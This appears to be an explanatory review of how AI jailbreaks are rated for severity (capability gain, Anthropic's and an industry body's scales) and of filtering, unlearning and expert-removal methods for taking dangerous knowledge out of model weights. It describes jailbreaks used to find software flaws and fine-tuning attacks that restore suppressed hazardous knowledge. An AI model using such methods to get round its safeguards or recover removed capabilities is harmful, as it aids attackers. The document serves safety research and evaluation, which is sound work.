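Let $J$ be the most harmful performance an attacker can get with a jailbreak, and $b$ the most they can get from everything else available to them, such as other models, scanning software and published attack code. The *capability gain* is then

$$\text{gain} = \max(0,\; J - b).$$

If Haiku 4.5 can do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 can, the gain is zero.

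Successes by weaker models are fairly strong evidence here, because poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more. However, a tester who already knows where the flaw is can make the problem much easier, for instance by showing the model only the few relevant lines of code. Anthropic's account doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts each model had or the number of false alarms each raised. An attacker searching a large, unfamiliar program would have to sort real flaws from false alarms without help.

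A more serious limitation is that Anthropic compared the models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Those are examples of what the technique can do, so they give only a lower bound on $J$. Haiku 4.5 may match these examples and still fall far short of the best results the technique could get from Fable 5.

Testers could check this by using the technique on increasingly difficult tasks, including some that otherwise only Mythos 5 can solve. If the jailbroken Fable 5 fails where the weaker models do, the technique adds little. If it also solves the tasks that had required Mythos 5, the technique gives access to something close to the ceiling. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't report results from such a test.

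The choice of task can greatly change the answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave six Claude models recent security patches and measured whether they could work backwards to the flaws. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
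|---|---|---|
| Trigger flaws in part of the Firefox browser (18 flaws) | 14 | 11 |
| Turn those flaws into working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Trigger flaws in the core of Windows (21 flaws) | 18 | 15 |
| Go from a restricted Windows account to full control | Succeeded | Failed |

Opus 4.8 did nearly 80 percent as well as Mythos Preview at triggering flaws, but it produced a quarter as many exploits. How much the stronger model seems to add therefore depends on which task is used to compare them. Amazon's report was mostly about identifying vulnerabilities, where weaker models are more likely to keep up.

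Anthropic also applies the label "less capable" to models of very different ability. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of expert-level cybersecurity tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. A finding that GPT-5.5 can reproduce might therefore still be near the limit of what any model could do at the time. Haiku 4.5's success is much better evidence that the exploit demonstration was routine.

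When the weaker models fail, the comparison is harder to interpret. A tester who made little effort with them will set $b$ too low and make the jailbreak look worse than it is. AISI acknowledges that its own cybersecurity tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune them for the tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A developer judging a jailbreak of its own model has an incentive to make the gain look small. It can do this by working hard to elicit its rivals' abilities and doing little to find out how far the jailbreak extends.

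### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

In early July, days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The FMF's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Kumari reports in *Explained*. Both scales cover only cybersecurity, and neither is final. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its ratings before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

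The two have nearly the same four axes. The FMF scores each axis from 0 to 3, while Anthropic scores capability gain up to 4.

| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools offer | Anthropic: expert-level results, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences. FMF: performance similar to that of the model without safeguards |
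| Breadth (FMF: capability scope) | Anthropic: works on a single vulnerability. FMF: works for one action or target | FMF: works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization (FMF: ease of deployment) | FMF: a knowledgeable person has to steer the model | FMF: a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability (FMF: ease of discovery) | Anthropic: requires months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. FMF: requires heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | The technique is public |

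Anthropic rates capability gain by how much hacking expertise the output replaces, and ease of weaponization by how skilled the attacker has to be at using language models. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the correct ones, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a fix will take a long time, if the jailbreak can be combined with another, or if a single output, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself.

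That last reason covers a weakness in the breadth axis. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they concern high-risk subjects. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability could shut down a power grid. A fair rating would therefore depend on the reviewers' discretion.

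The FMF groups the first two axes as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds the results to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak with zero capability gain can still be harmful, and the FMF expects developers to deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

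Under the FMF's definition of the highest gain, the worst ratings depend on how close a jailbreak comes to the model's full capability. Suppose existing tools let an attacker score 40 out of 100 on some harmful task, and the model would score 82 without safeguards. A jailbreak that reaches 80 recovers almost all the capability the safeguards were blocking, so it should get a 3. One that reaches 45 also helps the attacker, but far less.

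This definition uses different comparisons for the two ends of the axis, so the same jailbreak could fit both. A jailbreak of a weak model could unlock everything the model can do, which would score 3, and still give attackers nothing they don't already have, which would score 0. The intended score seems to be 0, since the FMF designed the scale for jailbreaks that go beyond existing tools.

Some older scales make no such comparison. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

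$$10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,S + 0.3\,F),$$

where $V$ is the share of AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects, $M$ the share of models, $S$ the share of subjects it works on and $F$ the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80 percent quality, and scores 6.95 out of 10. It would get the same score if the answers were in every textbook. Wide reach raises this score, whereas on the other two scales the ability of many models to give the same help lowers the capability gain. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding out how general a weakness is than for judging the harm it could do.

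### One invented finding on both scales

Suppose a tester with special access spends three months looking for weaknesses in a new model and finds a jailbreak. It lets a novice carry out two unrelated types of automated attack, with the model working nearly as well as it would without safeguards. The results are as good as an expert's and could do severe damage, and no other tool produces results nearly as good. The tester reports the jailbreak only to the developer.

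| Situation | Anthropic's scale | FMF's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tester and the developer know the technique | Capability gain 4, high scores for breadth and ease of weaponization, discoverability 0 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 out of 12 |
| Somebody publishes it | The highest scores on all four axes, so CJS-4 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 out of 12, so critical |
| A year later, widely available models can do the same things | Capability gain 0, so CJS-0 | Capability gain 0, so left to ordinary policies |

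The second row resembles one of Anthropic's own examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates that prompt CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). At the other extreme, a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

Amazon's jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0, or informational, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak made possible. It would get that rating even though it led the government to cut off access to two models in most of the world. But the rating wouldn't independently support Anthropic's defence, because it would be based on the same comparison with weaker models.

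### When other tools catch up

In the last row of the table, the jailbreak and the model are unchanged, but the rating falls to zero because other tools have improved. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging program used in a vast amount of software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could, would have been serious. If someone uses a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

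Log4Shell is a favourable example for this approach because the rating fell as the danger fell. Defenders have had years to repair their systems, and the scanners that make the jailbreak useless to attackers also help owners find any systems they missed. But a rating can also fall because attackers have gained new tools. If several freely available models become able to find unknown flaws and write attacks for them, a jailbreak of one more model with the same ability will add nothing and will also be rated zero, even though the danger has risen.

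The difference is clearer with numbers. Suppose serious damage requires a score of 60 and a jailbroken model scores 70.

| | Best other tool | Jailbroken model | Capability gain | Most an attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| July | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

In January an attacker needs the jailbreak to do serious damage, so fixing it prevents harm. By July anyone with the other tool can do the same damage, so a fix achieves little. The developer is right to treat the falling rating as a reason to spend its time on something else. But the rating is misleading for a government trying to judge how worried to be about cyberattacks, because more people can do serious damage in July than in January.

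The baseline in cybersecurity is rising quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At the February rate, models could complete tasks nearly six times as long after a year. If widely available models improved at this rate too, a jailbreak that scored zero in 2027 could help with much more serious work than one that scored zero in 2026.

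Unreleased models suggest where the baseline may go next. In October Anthropic announced that an unreleased research model had developed attack code for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, as TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports. For Chrome, the model combined four vulnerabilities to run code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain attacks. The work took place in a research setting, and there is no confirmed use of the code in real attacks. A jailbreak that gave the public this ability today would presumably score very high on capability gain, but its score would fall if other companies' models caught up.

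The baseline also affects what Fable 5 is supposed to block. Anthropic calls vulnerabilities high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find them, and low-risk if other models or tools already can. It wants Fable 5 to help with low-risk vulnerabilities because defenders need to find and fix them. If Anthropic keeps applying this rule, it will be able to permit more advanced work as competitors' models improve.

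Rating each model separately can also leave every company waiting for the others to act. Suppose five companies have lightly safeguarded models that would each let an attacker reach 70, and nothing else gets an attacker above 40. A jailbreak of any one model has a gain of zero, because the attacker could use one of the other four. No company gains much by fixing its own model first, but if all five fixed theirs, attackers would be left with 40, well below the level needed for serious damage. The FMF could account for this by also rating a jailbreak as if every member had fixed the same weakness.

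Another partial remedy is to add a second score measured against a fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for whole models in biology. The score relative to today's tools could help developers decide what to fix first, while the score relative to the tools of a fixed year could show whether attackers' maximum capability is increasing.

### Developers as their own judges

The companies that wrote these scales will also use them to judge faults in their own products. Resilient Cyber compares this to software makers maintaining their own ratings of security flaws, and would prefer a more independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author has a stake in this, as a founding member of OWASP's competing project to score AI vulnerabilities.

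Developers have the most room for judgement when scoring capability gain. They choose which other models to compare with, how much effort to put into eliciting those models' capabilities, and which tasks to use. Outsiders can repeat some of that work, since many of the rival models are public. But they can't easily check whether a jailbreak reaches the FMF's highest score, because this requires a comparison with the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer has. Anthropic's rule that reviewers may raise a calculated level but never lower it offers some protection, but only if the capability gain has been scored honestly, because a score of zero ends the calculation.

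Access for outside testers would help more. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Anthropic adds that the authorities can also examine the safeguards and that it will notify them of significant new jailbreaks. If government testers can also use the model without its safeguards, they could estimate the ceiling and score a jailbreak without relying on the company's comparison.

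Even an honest rating of a jailbreak leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber draws this lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores measure how severe a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. To set repair deadlines for federal bodies, the US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced these scores with a method that takes more account of circumstances. Similarly, a jailbreak may do little harm on a customer-service chatbot but a great deal on a model that can change a company's live systems. The developer can rate the technique, but each organisation that uses the model would have to work out what the technique could do there. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do this.

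## Lowering the ceiling by taking knowledge out of the weights

The model's capabilities limit how much harm a jailbreak can enable. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 did not change the model. A developer can also try to make the model less capable of harm. If that works, it lowers the ceiling on misuse both for people who get past the safeguards and for people who download the weights.

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model so that this material affects only a part that the developer later deletes. If the model is already trained, the developer can try to make it unlearn the dangerous knowledge, or move that knowledge into new parts and delete those.

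Siddiqui and colleagues argue that controlling a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment, which is training the model to behave as its developers intend. Good behaviour in ordinary use is evidence of alignment but not of missing knowledge, so researchers usually retrain the model to test whether the knowledge is gone.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. Their filter first searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of documents pass this check and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the others and discards those that look dangerous. Because the word search takes little computing and handles most of the documents, the whole filter needs less than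 1 percent as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had caught.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

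The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models' scores on the dangerous material stayed low, whereas defences added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such defence, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same articles had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the dangerous subjects.

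The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. An attacker may need just a few examples on almost any subject to recover knowledge that is still in the model but suppressed. But if the model never had the knowledge, the attacker has to find texts that contain it, which is hard for someone who wanted the model's help because they lacked the expertise. This gives less protection when more of the dangerous material is already public.

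The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with incorrect biology, then mixed the results into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

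### Why halving gpt-oss's biology data changed little

OpenAI also reduced the biology in the training data for gpt-oss by removing hazardous material with filters built for GPT-4o and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To check the effect of cutting the datasets, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two models do about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics. After both had been trained in the same way to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

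This result can be consistent with the success of O'Brien's filter because the two studies removed very different amounts of data. If a fact appears in 400 documents, halving the data leaves 200 of them, which is plenty for a model to learn from, while a filter that catches 98 percent leaves only 8.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model learns from the few documents a filter misses. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. The models' Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed a small share of those stories. A model gets most of the benefit from its first examples, so halving a large supply has little effect.

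The tests differed too. O'Brien's questions depended on specific facts, which come from a small number of documents. Several of OpenAI's tests ask the model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and a strong model can work some of that out from general biology.

OpenAI's comparison is also weaker evidence because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, and other differences between them could have hidden some loss of capability from halving the data. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained models that differed only in their data and any added safeguards. OpenAI's result is a good reason to doubt that halving a subject's data removes a capability, but it is little evidence about the effect of removing nearly all of that data.

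Wallace and colleagues suggest that because removing half the biology data had so little effect, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they warn that restoring the hazardous documents the filter removed could make the model more dangerous. Both may be true, because a model learns less from additional text on a familiar subject than from text on a subject it has never seen.

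### The record of unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Developers can quickly apply unlearning to a finished model, but the knowledge has often come back.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a leading method. RMU trains a model so that dangerous text pushes its internal activity in a random direction, while the model processes other text much as before. On a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 64.4 percent to 29.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Further training on ten examples, none of which contained the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, raised the score to 61.6 percent, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

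A model trained only to refuse such questions behaved similarly, reaching 57.0 percent after the same ten examples. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge. Che and colleagues later recovered knowledge from models made with eight unlearning methods.

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate how useful the recovered knowledge is to someone who needs a reliable explanation. The RMU model scored 53.9 percent with an optimised prompt and no change to its weights, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

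Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated why harmless training brings deleted facts back. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and made it unlearn 10 of them. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked about the same 10 authors but never asked for their names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the questions the model had unlearned. The second set restored the deleted names much more effectively. With one unlearning method, a few training steps on the second set restored names that the first set never did.

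The unlearning had apparently suppressed both the facts and the form of the questions and answers, so training on that form removed the suppression. Yoon and colleagues therefore reworded the material in many ways before the model unlearned it. They report that this consistently reduced the return of deleted facts, and that the model unlearned faster and kept more of its other abilities.

This is an improvement, but it concerns harmless further training, and an attacker can train on the dangerous subject itself. The facts to be erased were also about invented authors, and the model had learned them in a late round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way can be much easier to erase than facts from pre-training.

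McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, try to do less damage to everything the model should keep. Simple unlearning changes the weights in whatever direction most reduces the chance of the unwanted text. Their method, K-FADE, also takes into account how much each change would affect the model's other outputs:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_F(\theta).$$

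Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla L_F$ is the direction that makes the unwanted text less likely. The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the model's output on harmless text is to changes in the weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, and changing either one would suppress the unwanted text equally well, but changing the first affects harmless text 100 times as strongly. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ makes the change to the first weight 100 times smaller than the change to the second.

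K-FADE suppressed dangerous material with less effect on other outputs than earlier methods, but further training still weakened the suppression. The researchers could save the change to the weights and often reapply it successfully after such training. This helps a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, because the company can reapply the change after each fine-tuning. It does not protect an open-weight model, since an attacker who has recovered the knowledge would have no reason to remove it again.

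### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filters discard some harmless documents and miss some dangerous ones. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter O'Brien's team used catches 98 percent of the documents it targets, but only 44 percent of what it flags belongs to that group, so more than half of the discarded documents are harmless.

Shilov and colleagues, in work at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, designed a method that is less affected by such mistakes. Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer of the model for the dangerous subject. They then treated the training text in three ways.

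| Training text | Main part of the model | Part set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the dangerous subject | Does not learn from it | Learns from it |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Learns from it | Learns from it |
| Labelled as harmless | Learns from it | Switched off |

Switching off the set-aside part for some of the harmless text trains the main part to work without it. After training, the developer sets the weights in the set-aside part to zero.

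The advantage comes from text that nobody labelled correctly. Once the set-aside part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the dangerous subject mostly changes that part too, so deleting the part removes much of what the model learned from text the filter missed. In the experiment with Spanish stories, one model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model that had read about 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 percent as many.

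The researchers also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out only articles on biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained every model until it could predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

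| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the set-aside part | 92 million tokens |

The new method resisted retraining seven times as well as RMU but no better than the strict filter. The model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one did, but the developer needs about 5 or 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability. The same training run produces a full version of the model, which the developer could offer to vetted researchers before making the deletion.

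### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Setting aside part of a model only works if the developer does it before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished models with a method called REX. It applies to *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Qwen3.5, one of the three models studied, has 256 experts in each layer, and the router picks 8 for each token.

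REX has roughly these steps:

1. Find the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for general text. Add copies of 8 of them to each layer, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training so that dangerous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. Train the router to send dangerous text to the new experts.
3. Remove the new experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to suppress what is left.

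A control experiment suggests that the new experts contain the knowledge. On a model called Intern-S2, removing them lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while removing the same number of other experts at random left it at about 79 percent.

Jin and colleagues then gave the models ordinary further training on 250 million tokens of material that excluded the life sciences. How much knowledge returned depended on whether they removed the experts before or after that training.

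| WMDP-Bio score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Further training with the experts attached, which are then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

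The headline result for Qwen3.5 is 42.8 percent, far better than the 78.3 percent for RMU alone. It requires the new experts to be attached during the further training, so that they absorb any dangerous knowledge that returns. The developer can arrange this before release, but people who download the public model can't, because the developer has kept the experts. The 63.0 percent for training without the experts is therefore a better guide to what happens when those people train the model further.

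Further training seems to have undone the unlearning by RMU but not the removal of the experts. On Qwen3.5, removing the experts lowered the score to 62.9 percent, RMU lowered it to 32.4, and further training raised it back to 63.0. Intern-S2's scores followed almost the same pattern. On Gemma 4, however, some of the effect of RMU survived the training.

Removing the experts therefore reduces the model's knowledge, and the reduction lasts through ordinary training, but in two of the three models much of the knowledge remains. These scores also come from training on harmless material. An attacker would train on text about the dangerous subject, which should restore more of the knowledge.

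### How much retraining counts as a lot

Combining filtering with unlearning may resist retraining better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filter the training data, then use some of the discarded documents for unlearning during pre-training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about a billion parameters.

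At the largest size, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text before it could predict research articles from PubMed, a medical database, as well as an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU after filtering needed 0.15 million, and one trained with DETER needed 2.09 million. DETER models needed about 3 times as much text as filtered models at the smallest size and 20 times as much at the largest, and DETER caused little loss of general ability.

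Even 2.09 million tokens is a tiny amount of text. O'Brien's filtered models still did badly after 305 million, and Shilov's needed 85 million or more to recover. But the studies define recovery differently, so these figures don't show that DETER is the weakest of the three. O'Brien's models had to answer questions about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's only had to predict medical articles as well as a model trained on general web pages, and some of their recovery may come from learning the articles' style and vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the fastest training settings they could find.

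On medical exam questions, the DETER models remained worse than the filtered ones throughout the retraining, which is better evidence that they lacked knowledge. But by the end they were no worse than models trained with a more precise filter, which removes individual words instead of whole documents. A claim that a model "resists" some number of tokens of retraining therefore means little unless we know which test was used to determine that the knowledge had returned. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

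### When the missing facts come from elsewhere

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

The effect of removing knowledge from the weights depends on what the attacker was missing. If they lacked a fact that is easy to look up, they could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. If they needed help understanding a technical paper or combining several of them, a filtered model with good general ability could still help a lot.

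Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous passages supplied to them, so it complements filtering. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with such passages. Harmless outputs from a well-guarded model can also make another model more capable, so removing knowledge from one model does not determine what an attacker can do with several.

### Skills that harmful and useful work share

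Removal works best when the dangerous capability depends on facts that few other tasks need. Many dangerous capabilities instead use skills that harmless tasks also need. HazardArena, a benchmark for models that control robots, pairs safe tasks with unsafe ones. A robot that has learned to pour water into a glass could pour bleach into it with the same movement. A developer can't remove the harmful skill without removing the useful one, so the robot needs to recognise when it shouldn't pour.

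Cybersecurity has the same problem, because someone who repairs a software flaw first has to find and understand it. A developer could filter attack manuals out of the training data, but the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs work and fail. Jin and colleagues used REX to lower scores on multiple-choice questions about hacking, but lower scores don't show that a model has become worse at breaking into systems.

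Even in biology, the removal affects more than the dangerous knowledge. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology knowledge, the models also did worse on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Qwen3.5 fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Across the three models, 57 to 75 percent of the decline came from ten biology and health subjects, which make up only 15 percent of the questions. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4 to 53.6 percent, although later training brought it back to 69.9.

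Filtering is also a poor way to change how a model behaves. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique but can be offensive without it, so bad behaviour can emerge without any particular set of documents. If this hypothesis is right, developers can use filtering to help control what a model knows, but they need other methods to control what it tends to do.

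### Will it work on larger models?

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that worry developers. Shilov's largest model had 254 million parameters and O'Brien's had 6.9 billion. Models this small can't do much that is dangerous, so the researchers had to measure how well the models predicted text or answered factual questions. Nobody has shown that a given drop on those measures would stop a leading model from helping someone build a weapon.

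DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, and in Shilov's experiments less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the main part of larger models. Both trends are encouraging, but the largest models tested had about 1 billion and 64 million parameters respectively, so the trends would have to continue at much larger sizes.

Removal may also get harder as models grow. Shilov and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses may be enough to teach them the material. Larger models also reason better, and may work out a missing fact from the general science around it. The gpt-oss result is consistent with both concerns, though it doesn't establish either. Jin and colleagues tested both REX and unlearning on models of around 30 billion parameters. Further training brought back much of the knowledge that unlearning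 had suppressed, and removing the experts left much of it in place.

### Choosing between filtering, removal and safeguards

The choice depends mainly on who will hold the weights and on how easily the dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge.

| | Dangerous facts that few other tasks need | Skills shared with ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Rely on safeguards, and filter the data as a second layer | Rely on safeguards, with wider access for vetted users |
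| Open-weight model | Filter before training, or remove experts from a finished model, then test by retraining | Removal would cost too much useful ability, so decide whether the full capability is safe to release |

For a hosted model, safeguards should usually come first, because they can cover shared skills as well as facts. Filtering is still worth considering for a new model, because it limits what a jailbreak can extract and adds little to the cost of training. A developer who wants biologists to keep the knowledge could give them a version with the removable parts left in. Alternatively, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database of sensitive material only when it is working for a trusted user.

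What is in the weights matters much more for an open-weight model. If the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest, thorough filtering before training has the best evidence behind it, but removing only half of the dangerous data is not enough. If the model is already trained, removing experts is more durable than unlearning, but on current results it should not be the only reason for calling a model safe. Unlearning by itself is a weak basis for releasing weights, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo it, even unintentionally.

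After using any of these methods, the developer still needs to test the model with malicious fine-tuning. If a realistic attacker would have the resources to restore the capability, or if the developer can't remove it without ruining the model for ordinary work, the remaining way to keep it from attackers is to keep the weights private.
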